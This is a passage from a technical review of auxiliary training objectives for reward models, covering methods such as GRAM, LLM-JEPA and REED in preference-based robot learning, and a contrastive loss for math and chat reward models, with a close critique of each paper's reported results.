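Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning don't teach a model enough about how responses relate to prompts. Their generative reward model, GRAM, adds a training stage to fill this gap. GRAM reads a prompt and two responses, then writes "A" or "B" to indicate which is better. In the added stage, before any training on labels, it learns to write both responses to each prompt, with the loss −log π([y_a, y_b] | x).

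The second stage trains GRAM on the labels, with 10% of the target probability moved to the wrong letter. If z is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong letters, the loss equals −log σ(z) + 0.1·z, which is a Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on large gaps. The loss is lowest at z = log 9 ≈ 2.2, so training never pushes the model to be more than 90% confident.

Wang and colleagues used the same 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs in both stages but ignored the labels in the first. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

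| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from a reward head | 72.8 | 74.1 |
| Generative | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Generative, with softened labels | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| GRAM | 83.6 | 85.1 |

Keeping the model's original way of producing text raised accuracy by about six points, which fits the view that pretraining is worth preserving. GRAM's unlabelled stage then added more than four points to a model that was already pretrained and instruction-tuned. This gain is evidence against the stronger claim that language models already have all the features they need. But GRAM takes an additional pass through the pairs, so part of the gain may come from more training.

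In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested how close the unlabelled data must be to the task. They fine-tuned reward models on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without the first stage. It rose to 67.4% with pretraining on 100,000 general response pairs with the summaries removed, to 71.6% with the summaries left in, and to 74.7% with only pairs of summaries. Over half of the largest gain was therefore achieved without any summaries in the pretraining pairs.

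### Adding latent prediction to fine-tuning

GRM and GRAM still predict tokens. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, instead added a self-predictive loss on the hidden states while fine-tuning language models. It needs two versions of the same content, such as a description in English and the code that carries it out:

L = L_next-token + λ·d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

Enc is the language model's representation of a passage, Pred predicts the code's representation from the text's, and d measures the angle between the prediction and the target.

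In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) repeated the LLM-JEPA method with Llama 3.2 1B on a task that turns English descriptions into search patterns. Average accuracy over five seeds was 53.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.8% with LLM-JEPA. Evidently, the extra loss either helped this pretrained model learn something that ordinary fine-tuning didn't, or kept it from overfitting. The second explanation is plausible because accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning dropped partway through training in four of the five runs.

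Pu and colleagues then added a memory of earlier training examples, which the model revisits at each step. This raised accuracy to 83.7% with the same amount of computation. When they applied the extra loss to the current examples instead of stored ones, accuracy still reached about 81.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on revisiting old examples. The gain may not depend on latent prediction either, since the extra loss also includes next-token prediction. The model with the memory made fewer errors even though its predicted and target representations matched slightly less well, so a closer match doesn't ensure better answers.

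A self-predictive loss on its own works badly for text. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, July 2026) traces the problem to squared error, which is lowest when the prediction is the average of all possible targets. Suppose the missing word in "the soup was ___" is equally likely to be "hot" or "cold", with features of 1 and −1. The best prediction is 0, which corresponds to neither word and leaves an error of 1. The encoder can remove this error by giving both words the same features, but this erases the difference between them. A next-token loss avoids the problem because the model can give each word a probability of 0.5.

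Dinh and Vo trained a text encoder only to predict the features of masked words. They pretrained it on 3 million sentences and compared it with BERT, a standard encoder that predicts the words themselves, pretrained on the same number. With both encoders frozen, BERT reached 81.9% accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, while the self-predictive encoder reached 50.0%, no better than chance. In a separate run, the self-predictive encoder's features were hard to predict from context long before they collapsed, as the explanation implies.

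They also point to a test by Huang and colleagues that varied the weight of the next-token loss in LLM-JEPA. Accuracy was 70.4% with both losses, 57.3% with next-token prediction alone, and 0% with latent prediction alone. The 0% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because without the next-token loss nothing trains the model to write the required answer. The film-review test is fairer because each encoder only had to supply features for a classifier.

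Latent prediction can also help larger models if it is combined with a generative loss. *ULME* (2026) trains Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to predict embeddings and generate text together. The largest scored 67.7% on HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 62.8% after fine-tuning on generation alone. None of the results for ULME, LLM-JEPA or ER-JEPA involve preference data. The need for matched pairs is also an obstacle, because a chosen and a rejected response are not two versions of the same content. According to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), Huang and colleagues later developed Semantic Tube Prediction to remove that need.

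### Larger and newer reward models

The reward models trained in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test GRM above 10 billion parameters. The newest backbones in the reward-model experiments come from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 families, all released in 2024.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of protecting pretrained features may depend on model size. Freezing some of a generative reward model's parameters raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 82.6% at 8 billion parameters but lowered it from 78.8% to 76.8% at 3 billion. GRM's regulariser also helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. If larger models start with better features, protecting those features should help them more, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

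## Whether auxiliary objectives save preference labels in control tasks

A reward model for a simulated robot, like a language reward model, learns from a teacher who picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. It starts with random weights, though, so it has no pretraining that an auxiliary objective could duplicate. Preference learning in simulation is still the closest test in control of whether an auxiliary objective can replace some of the labels.

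### Learning a reward from short clips

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) introduced the usual baseline. The agent first explores without a reward, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already seen, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. A teacher then compares pairs of clips about a second long. The reward network scores each step from the state s and action a, and adds up the scores in each clip:

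P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ r̂(s, a) over clip 1 − Σ r̂(s, a) over clip 2)

PEBBLE uses the Bradley-Terry model to train a reward network on preferences between clips of an agent's behavior. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the policy on the network's scores, and PEBBLE rescores all the stored experience whenever the network changes. In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE agents trained with 1,400 labels matched SAC agents trained on the true reward.

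The teacher in these experiments is usually a program that picks the clip with the higher true reward. This makes experiments fast and lets researchers measure success exactly. However, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls perfect simulated preferences unrealistic and provides simulated teachers that make various kinds of errors. PEBBLE's developers also acted as teachers, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip using 50 labels.

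One way to save labels is to let the reward model label more data itself. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added unlabelled pairs of clips to PEBBLE's training when the reward model was very confident about which clip was better, usually above 99%. It also cut shorter clips out of the labelled ones and kept the same label. On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 labels to match SAC, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF shows how much unlabelled experience can help without a separate prediction task.

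### Training the reward model to predict the next state

*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced REED, a method that adds a self-predictive objective to the reward network. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to images and more rival methods.

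The idea is that people judge outcomes, but PEBBLE's reward network scores an action without information about what happens next. In the hoop example, suppose the teacher wants the bead to reach the top, which it can do by moving clockwise from stop 5 or anticlockwise from stop 1. A network that can't predict where a move leads may need labels for both cases. If the network's features already represent the next stop, it only has to learn that the top is good.

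Labels also carry little information about how an environment works. In *RENEW* (2026), a model learned the transitions of small simulated environments from labels marking which of two predictions was closer to the truth. It needed about a million labels to become as accurate as a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

REED encodes the state and the action separately, then combines them into a vector z. A linear layer on z gives the reward. Another linear layer predicts the features of the next state, and small additional layers compress the prediction and its target into vectors ŷ and y. The distillation version of the loss is

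L = −cos(ŷ, sg(y))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and sg is the stop-gradient. The contrastive version is

L = −log [ exp(cos(ŷ, sg(y))/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(ŷ_k, y)/τ) ]

where ŷ_k are the predictions for other transitions in the batch and τ controls how strongly small differences count. Constant features minimise the distillation loss but not the contrastive one.

After the initial exploration, the walker and cheetah agents repeat the following loop every 20,000 steps:

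1. Add all new transitions to the stored data and train the encoder to predict the next state.
2. Copy the encoder into the reward network.
3. Ask the teacher about pairs on which an ensemble of three reward networks disagrees most, then train the networks on the labels.
4. Rescore the stored experience and continue training the policy.

With a budget of 50 labels, the teacher compares five pairs in each round. Each pair contains two 50-step clips, so the labels cover at most 5,000 of the 500,000 steps in a training run. The encoder can also learn from the unlabelled steps.

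### How many labels REED saves

The table shows results with sensor readings and a perfect teacher, averaged over ten seeds. A score of 1 means the agent earned as much true reward as an agent trained directly on that reward. Each score is an average over all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as final performance.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
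|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm, pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
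| Arm, pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
| Arm, sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| Arm, sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

The 0.83 for the quadruped comes from the 2022 paper and the appendix of the 2024 paper. The main table in the 2024 paper has 0.31 instead, and lists 0.83 with the same standard deviation for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net. The two entries were probably swapped.

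The 2024 abstract reports that REED recovers 83% and 66% of the performance achieved with the true reward. The 83% is for the contrastive version on the quadruped, and the 66% is for the distillation version on the walker. The abstract also states that REED with 50 labels equals existing methods with 500 on all three locomotion tasks. Compared with PEBBLE, the averages support this only for the quadruped. On the walker, REED's best score with 50 labels is 0.66, against 0.74 for PEBBLE with 500, and on the cheetah the figures are 0.70 and 0.86. The standard deviations are around 0.2, so the walker results may not differ, but they don't establish that REED needs only a tenth as many labels.

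Results with intermediate label budgets give a better estimate of the savings. On the walker, contrastive REED scored 0.78 with 100 labels, enough to match PEBBLE with 500. On the cheetah, neither version of REED matched PEBBLE's 500-label score with 200 labels. The saving is therefore about fivefold on the walker, less than 2.5-fold on the cheetah and more than tenfold on the remaining task.

SURF achieved over half of REED's improvement on the walker and cheetah with 50 labels, but less than a quarter on the quadruped. Much of the benefit of unlabelled experience may not require predicting the next state.

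The gains also depend on the policy's learning algorithm. Metcalf and colleagues added REED to an older method that trains the policy with PPO, which is often used for language models. With 50 labels, the walker's score rose only from 0.51 to 0.58, and the cheetah's fell from 0.50 to 0.44 or 0.47, depending on the loss. The quadruped still improved substantially. Metcalf and colleagues think the gains were generally smaller because the PPO agents learned more slowly and so produced less varied experience.

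Wrong labels still hurt performance with REED. With 1,000 labels on the quadruped, contrastive REED's score fell from 1.1 to 0.63 when the simulated teacher got 10% of its answers wrong, and PEBBLE's fell from 0.86 to 0.53.

Language-model developers usually finish training the reward model before they train the policy. Metcalf and colleagues tested something similar by freezing REED's reward network and training a new policy from scratch. On the quadruped, with more than 200 labels, the new policy learned faster than one trained on the true reward, so REED's benefit didn't depend on training the reward network and policy together, at least on that task. On the walker, the new policy usually did slightly worse than the policy that had trained alongside the reward network.

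### Why the manipulation tasks were harder

The distillation version collapsed on both robot-arm tasks when the input was sensor readings. Pairs of stored states in these tasks were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, so an encoder could give every state nearly the same features, ignore the action and still achieve an almost perfect loss. With images, where the average similarity was 0.7, the distillation version didn't collapse, and it raised the average score for pressing the button from 0.24 to 0.41.

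The contrastive version avoided collapse, but Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise the next state by the goal's position without learning how the arm moves. The sensor readings include this position, which stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes. An encoder can recognise the bead's next picture by the wall in the same way.

The modest gains on these tasks may come entirely from REED's change to the reward network rather than from the auxiliary loss. Metcalf and colleagues also tested the changed network, which encodes states and actions separately, without the loss. With a perfect teacher, it matched or beat contrastive REED at seven of eight label budgets across the two tasks. With 2,500 labels, it scored 0.58 on the button task and 0.33 on the sweeping task, compared with 0.49 and 0.21 for REED.

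The auxiliary loss clearly improved scores on locomotion tasks. With 250 labels, the changed network without it scored 0.53 on the walker and 0.51 on the quadruped, slightly below PEBBLE, while contrastive REED scored 0.85 and 0.98.

### Predicting dynamics or just training the encoder

Even an auxiliary task that doesn't involve dynamics might help, because it trains the encoder on more data. To test this, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with a task that matches an image to a slightly altered copy of itself. This task uses the distillation loss and all the stored images, but no information about actions or their effects. The table shows scores for agents that learn from images, averaged over five budgets from 50 to 1,000 labels.

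| Task | PEBBLE | Matching altered images | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Dynamics seem to matter, especially when labels are scarce. With 50 labels on the walker, image matching left the score at 0.06, while REED raised it to 0.18 or 0.28. But Metcalf and colleagues go too far in attributing the improvement specifically to dynamics, because image matching accounts for about a third of the gain from REED's distillation version on the walker, three fifths on the quadruped and over four fifths on the cheetah. They also report that REED always beat image matching, yet on the cheetah with 250 labels the distillation version scored 0.07 and image matching 0.14.

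The control changes more than the content of the task, because image matching trains only the state encoder, while REED also trains the layers that combine states with actions. A cleaner control would keep REED's network and loss but pair each state and action with the wrong next state. The image test also can't show what caused the larger gains with sensor readings.

### Learning the features before collecting labels

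REED learns its features while the agent gathers experience. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead pretrains features on stored experience without rewards, which is closer to how language models learn. The method multiplies two feature vectors, one for the current state and action and one for a future state, to represent how often the agent will visit that future state, with sooner visits counting more.

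If the reward is a weighted sum of the second vector's entries, a few hundred weights are enough to specify the task. Fitting these weights to preference labels is then a logistic regression, much like training a linear reward head on a frozen language model. The pretrained policy takes the weights as input, so it can attempt the new task without further training.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues used 2,000 simulated labels and compared their method with five other offline methods. The scores below are averages over four tasks for each robot.

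| Robot | Best other method | Frozen features | Fine-tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass, moving to a target | 338 | 69 | 571 |

On the quadruped, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the fine-tuned score by only about 10%. Frozen features beat the other methods on the first two robots but failed on the third. Fine-tuning improved results on all three robots, as it did for the language reward models whose frozen backbones improved little with more labels.

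Pretraining also supplies a policy, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better reward learning. On three datasets with real human labels, the results were closer. The fine-tuned method scored 89 against 75 for the best competing method on one, 71 against 70 on another, and 70 against 76 on the third.

### What changes with text

The log-probability of a recorded episode, given its starting state, has two parts:

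log p(episode) = Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The first sum describes how the agent in the recording chose actions, and the second describes how the environment responded. REED's objective trains features to capture the environment's response.

In a single-turn response, the second sum is zero because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the uncertainty is about whether a writer would answer "Sydney". Next-token prediction therefore models the people who wrote the data, including their mistakes, and gives "Sydney" a high probability if many of them make that mistake.

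Text describes a world with its own dynamics, and to predict how a sentence about a dropped glass ends, a model must learn what happens to glass. It learns this from the text, and an auxiliary loss for predicting the state after a known token adds no new facts about glass. That loss could still rearrange the hidden states in a useful way, but REED's results don't show that it would.

A direct copy of REED's loss might also have both problems seen with the robot arm. Adding one token to a 500-token response changes very little, so features that barely change could predict the next state well. If the negatives come from responses to other prompts, the network can pick out the right continuation by its topic.

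Dialogue and tool use reintroduce unknown transitions, such as the output of a program's tests. For a language agent, predicting that output is the closest counterpart to REED's objective. However, a reward model that reads the whole transcript already has the test results in its input when it gives a score. REED's network must score an action without its outcome, so a closer match to that network would be a critic or reward model that scores a proposed command before the agent runs it.

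| Condition in the REED experiments | Does it hold for language reward models? |
|---|---|
| Labels are scarce and unlabelled behaviour is plentiful | Often; the Generalizable Reward Model's gains on RewardBench were also larger with fewer labels |
| The encoder starts with random weights | No, it starts from a pretrained language model |
| The environment's response is unknown | Not in a single-turn response, but yes with tools or a user who replies |
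| The network scores an action before seeing its outcome | Not for a finished response, but yes for a critic or a model that scores proposed tool calls |
| The encoder keeps learning from the current policy's behaviour | Usually not, though developers can collect new responses and retrain it |
| A simulated teacher gives perfect labels in the main results | No, human judges make mistakes and disagree |

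REED's results therefore give little reason to expect next-state prediction to save labels for single-turn responses. They give more reason to try it for scoring tool calls in unfamiliar software, where a pretrained model may not predict a command's effects accurately and expert judgements are expensive.

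## A contrastive objective in language reward models

REED's next-state loss is of little use for single-turn responses. Nath and colleagues added a different objective, taken from control, to language reward models. It estimates which later states an action makes more likely. They then trained policies on the reward models' scores. Their paper is the most direct test of whether a representation objective from reinforcement learning carries over to preference training.

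### Estimating which goals an action can reach

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal state as well as the current state and must learn to reach the goal. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that a contrastive loss can learn a Q-function for this problem. They set the reward to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal. The Q-value of an action is then the probability that the agent is at the goal at a randomly chosen future moment, with sooner moments more likely to be chosen.

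Their method trains two encoders, φ for a state and action and ψ for a future state. The critic is the inner product f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g). A positive example combines a state and action with a later state g⁺ from the same episode. A negative example combines them with a state g⁻ that followed some randomly chosen state and action in the data. The loss is

L = −log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

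and, as with the NetHack encoder, the optimum is a log-ratio, this time for each action:

f\*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s, a) is the Q-value, and p(g), the probability of reaching g at all, is the same for every action. The action with the highest f therefore also has the highest Q-value.

Suppose the goal on the hoop is the top, the bead is at stop 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent moves at random after its first move. An anticlockwise first move gives the top a probability of 0.259, and a clockwise one gives 0.134. A random later state is the top one time in six, so the critic should output log(0.259 × 6) ≈ 0.44 for the anticlockwise move and log(0.134 × 6) ≈ −0.22 for the clockwise one.

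Here the contrastive loss trains the critic itself rather than serving as an auxiliary objective. In an offline test with a simulated ant in six mazes, Eysenbach and colleagues' method beat all the others in five. In the two hardest mazes, it scored 48.6 and 54.1, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, a widely used offline algorithm. Researchers continue to develop the method for control. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) uses the same kind of critic to learn from sequences of actions, and *PRTS* (2026) trains a vision-language model for robots to match actions with written instructions.

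### Adapting the loss to text

Nath and colleagues treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward model's hidden state at a token depends on both, so this one vector represents the state and action together. The hidden state at any later token can represent the goal.

For each preference pair, the training program picks two random tokens from the preferred response. The hidden states of the earlier and later tokens form the positive example. The program then picks another token from the preferred response and any token from the rejected response, and their hidden states form the negative example. The critic f is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states in each example.

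In a problem about someone who has ten pens and gives away three, suppose the preferred solution contains "start with ten, subtract three" and the rejected one contains "start with ten, add three". Suppose also that the program picks "ten" and "subtract" as the positive example, with a cosine of 0.6, and "ten" and "add" as the negative one, with a cosine of 0.2. Then σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65 and 1 − σ(0.2) ≈ 0.45, so the contrastive loss is −log 0.65 − log 0.45 ≈ 1.24. If training moves the cosines to 0.9 and −0.3, the loss falls to about 0.90.

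Training adds this term to the Bradley-Terry loss with a weight λ. Nath and colleagues tried λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and kept 0.5, which gave the most stable training. If the reward head scores the two solutions 2 and 1, the total loss in the example is 0.31 + 0.5 × 1.24 ≈ 0.93.

The paper prints the contrastive loss without the minus signs. Minimising the printed formula would push related states apart and pull unrelated ones together, the opposite of what the text describes. The error probably arose from reusing the expression in Eysenbach and colleagues' paper, which correctly maximises it.

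After training, the model can also score partial responses without the reward head. Nath and colleagues average the hidden states at the last token of each preferred response in the training set, and call the result the goal state. They define a token's Q-value as the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the goal state.

### Is the similarity a Q-value?

Nath and colleagues rely on the earlier proof when they call these similarities Q-values, but their changes break the link.

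The proof requires negatives from the general distribution of future states, but here they come from the rejected response to the same prompt. Suppose a token raises the chance of reaching some state from 3% in the data as a whole to 30%. The original critic would output log 10 ≈ 2.3. If 30% of the rejected responses to that prompt also reach that state, the new critic should output 0. It learns what separates preferred from rejected responses, but not the progress common to both. The positive and negative examples also both start from a token in a preferred response, so the loss never trains the model to predict where a faulty partial solution leads.

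Cosine similarity also limits what the critic can represent. It lies between −1 and 1, so σ(f) can only lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the loss is at least 0.63 even when states are perfectly separated. Since e^f ranges from 0.37 to 2.72, the critic can represent at most a 7.4-fold difference between two tokens' chances of reaching a goal. A single wrong step in a maths problem can easily make a larger difference. Dividing the cosine by a small temperature would widen this range, but Nath and colleagues' formula doesn't include one. Eysenbach and colleagues used an unbounded inner product and found that normalising the vectors hurt performance.

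Using one encoder for both vectors also makes the similarity symmetric, although a solution only moves forwards. The goal vector is an average over thousands of different problems, so it isn't a state that any response could reach. Similarity to it measures how closely a partial solution resembles the end of a typical good one.

In practice, the Q-value closely tracks the reward. Nath and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between the two on partial solutions. This is unsurprising because a linear reward head, like the Q-value, compares the hidden state with a single direction. With a multi-layer head, the correlation fell to between 0.87 and 0.92, but the reward model became slightly less accurate on most tests.

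The loss can still be useful because it directly trains the hidden states in the middle of a response, which the ordinary reward loss trains only indirectly, through the last token. But spreading the preference label over the response explains any benefit better than learning a Q-function does.

### Results for the reward model

For the main experiments, Nath and colleagues built 257,584 pairs of solutions to math problems from the training sets of GSM8k (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, wrote the solutions. The preferred solution in each pair has the right final answer and the other has a wrong one, so the labels record correctness rather than human taste. The reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama already tuned to solve such problems by writing Python code.

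The table shows AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. Chance is 0.5. The last column is for a variant whose goal states come from arbitrary responses, which may be to different problems.

| Test set | Standard loss | With contrastive loss | With random goal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
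| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| Asdiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| mawps | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| svamp | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The contrastive loss helped on all seven test sets, including the five that supplied no training problems. With random goal states, the gain remained only on SVAMP and, barely, on MATH. Using random goals is close to a mismatched-target control, so this result suggests that an extra loss on the hidden states doesn't help just by regularising them. The paper is unclear about whether the positive goals were random too. If only the negatives were, this variant is closer than the successful version to the one in the original proof, which is further evidence that the benefit comes from contrasting good and bad answers to the same problem.

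The results also varied a lot with the choice of token positions. When Nath and colleagues took the goals only from the last tenth of each response, AUROC fell to 0.761 on svamp and 0.729 on mawps, below the scores of the model trained with the standard loss. The paper lists only one training seed for each reward model, so it is hard to know how much of such a swing is noise.

AUROC may also overstate the gain. Nath and colleagues scored one solution per problem, so every comparison is between solutions to different problems. The Bradley-Terry loss never compares scores across prompts, so it doesn't penalise a standard reward model for scoring all the solutions to one problem above those to another. The contrastive model could achieve a higher AUROC by scoring different problems on a common scale, or by giving higher scores to solutions to easy problems, without being better at choosing between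 two solutions to the same problem.

In another test, the contrastive reward model was better than the standard one at picking correct solutions. The base model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On MATH, the standard model's picks were right 43.8% of the time and the contrastive model's 51.7%. On GSM8k, they were right 80.8% and 84.6% of the time. The standard model was a weak baseline, though, since the base model solves 43.6% of MATH problems in a single attempt.

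Nath and colleagues also used the Q-values to filter the 50 solutions. They discarded any solution whose Q-value fell below zero at any token and took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH and from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8k. Stopping each MATH solution at its first negative Q-value would also save 55.6% of the tokens. But a vote among the five solutions with the highest ordinary scores from the same reward model reached 59.7% on MATH, so the Q-values were no more accurate than the ordinary scores there. Their advantage is that they allow early stopping, but the ordinary score on a partial solution might do that equally well, since the two agree closely.

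For chat, Nath and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of human judgements about conversations with an assistant. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%, or about 200 more correct rankings out of 8,550. The gain is smaller than those in mathematics, and this is their only reward-model result on human preferences.

The chat model was also used to steer another model's writing towards 20 highly rated examples. GPT-4 preferred the steered responses for helpfulness in 54.8% of cases, against 45.2% for a model fine-tuned on the same examples. The "9.6% improvement" in helpfulness reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between these win rates in percentage points. The comparison changes both the training and the way candidate text is scored, so it can't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

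### Smaller gains for the policy

Nath and colleagues then trained CodeLlama with PPO, using each reward model in separate runs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four runs per reward model.

| Test set | Before training | DPO | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
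| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Asdiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| mawps | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| svamp | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The contrastive reward model gave the better policy on every test set, by 1.7 points on average when weighted by size. It beat DPO by less than half a point on GSM8k and MATH. Its lead over DPO was larger on the other sets, where DPO left the policy worse than before training. The biggest gain over standard PPO, on algebra222, is about 11 problems out of 222. The 95% confidence intervals are mostly within half a point, but all four runs used the same reward model, so the intervals cover only the randomness of PPO and exclude any variation from retraining the reward models.

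On MATH, the gain was 7.9 points when the reward model picked the best of 50 solutions, but only 1.7 points when it was used to train the policy. A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. The preference pairs were also off-policy, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect here. Mixtral wrote the solutions in those pairs, but the reward model had to score CodeLlama's, which may contain different mistakes. Nath and colleagues acknowledge this and propose collecting new pairs from the policy and retraining the reward model, but they didn't test it.

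The PPO setup also limited how far the two policies could differ. Training made one pass over about 50,000 problems, with a KL penalty. It also included a small next-token loss on the preferred solutions, so both policies learned to imitate correct answers. In a single run five times as long, the gap on MATH narrowed from 2.3 points after the first pass to 1.3 after the last. The policy with the standard reward model finished at 45.2%, still below the 45.9% the other policy reached after one pass.

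Several comparisons are missing. Nath and colleagues didn't test their loss against other regularisers, such as the text loss of the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). They also didn't apply the ordinary reward loss at random tokens in the middle of the response, which would show whether the contrastive form matters or only the extra labels do. They could have rewarded the policy directly for correct answers, since they could check every final answer in the training set. A learned reward model is most useful where answers can't be checked this way, as in chat, but they ran no reinforcement learning there.

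### Other ways to spread a label over tokens

Later work has mostly replaced the contrastive loss instead of repeating the experiment. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the value of a partial response is the average value of its possible continuations. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the response is worth 0.8 after the next token. If that token had a probability of 0.95, the response's value before it must have been between 0.76 and 0.81. If the probability was 0.2, the earlier value could be anything from 0.16 to 0.96. The scores before and after a token should therefore agree most closely when that token is predictable.

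The ICRM method gives every partial response the label of the whole response and trains the partial response's score towards that label. It weights each loss term by the next token's probability under a separate language model, multiplied by the neighbouring score's confidence in the label. For example, a probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.7 give a weight of 0.63.

Zhou and colleagues added this loss to GRM. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, the average RewardBench score rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. But GRM's developers had reported 69.5% for the same setup, so retraining the baseline changed the score more than adding the loss did. Most of the gain also came from using the neighbour's confidence, a part of the method that the argument about probabilities doesn't explain. Removing it lowered the score to 73.5%, while removing the token probabilities lowered the score only to 75.2%.

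Almost none of the gain carried over to the policy. Zhou and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, then trained Gemma 2B on these pairs with DPO. When a stronger reward model scored the resulting policies, ICRM's averaged 0.678 and GRM's averaged 0.676. ICRM's policy won 50.6% of the direct comparisons and lost 47.3%, a difference of about 16 prompts out of 500.

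Training the reward model as a value function is a more direct way to give partial responses meaningful scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two squared-error terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls the score at every token towards the final score, and the other towards the score at the next token, with a stop-gradient on both targets. With a discount factor of 1 and a single reward at the end, these are the two standard losses for training a critic, so the score at a token should approach the expected final score. This is what Nath and colleagues wanted from their Q-values, and training for it this way requires no negatives or goal vector.

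Nikulkov tested the method on seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given only the first half of each response, ordinary reward models picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time. The new losses raised this to 88.9% for the largest model. Accuracy on complete responses changed little, by −0.6 to +0.4 points. More accurate scores partway through a response therefore don't necessarily improve the final ranking, at least when the baseline is already strong. These baselines ranked 84% to 94% of complete responses correctly, so they had less room to improve than Nath and colleagues' chat model.

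The same network could act as both reward model and critic in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19% without changing the quality of the policy. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) report a larger benefit from applying similar training to reward models that score each step of a solution. When combined with rewards for correct answers, their method needed only 2,500 training examples to match the performance other methods reached with 50,100.

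### Synthetic pairs and similar responses

Developers can also add training examples instead of a loss. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that creates new preference pairs without writing any text. LENS runs 1,000 labelled pairs through a frozen Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the final hidden state of each response. A small variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduces each hidden state to 16 numbers. An additional loss keeps preferred and rejected responses apart in this compressed space. LENS then adds random noise to the 16 numbers and decodes the result into a new hidden state with the original's label. A small reward head learns from both the real and synthetic examples.

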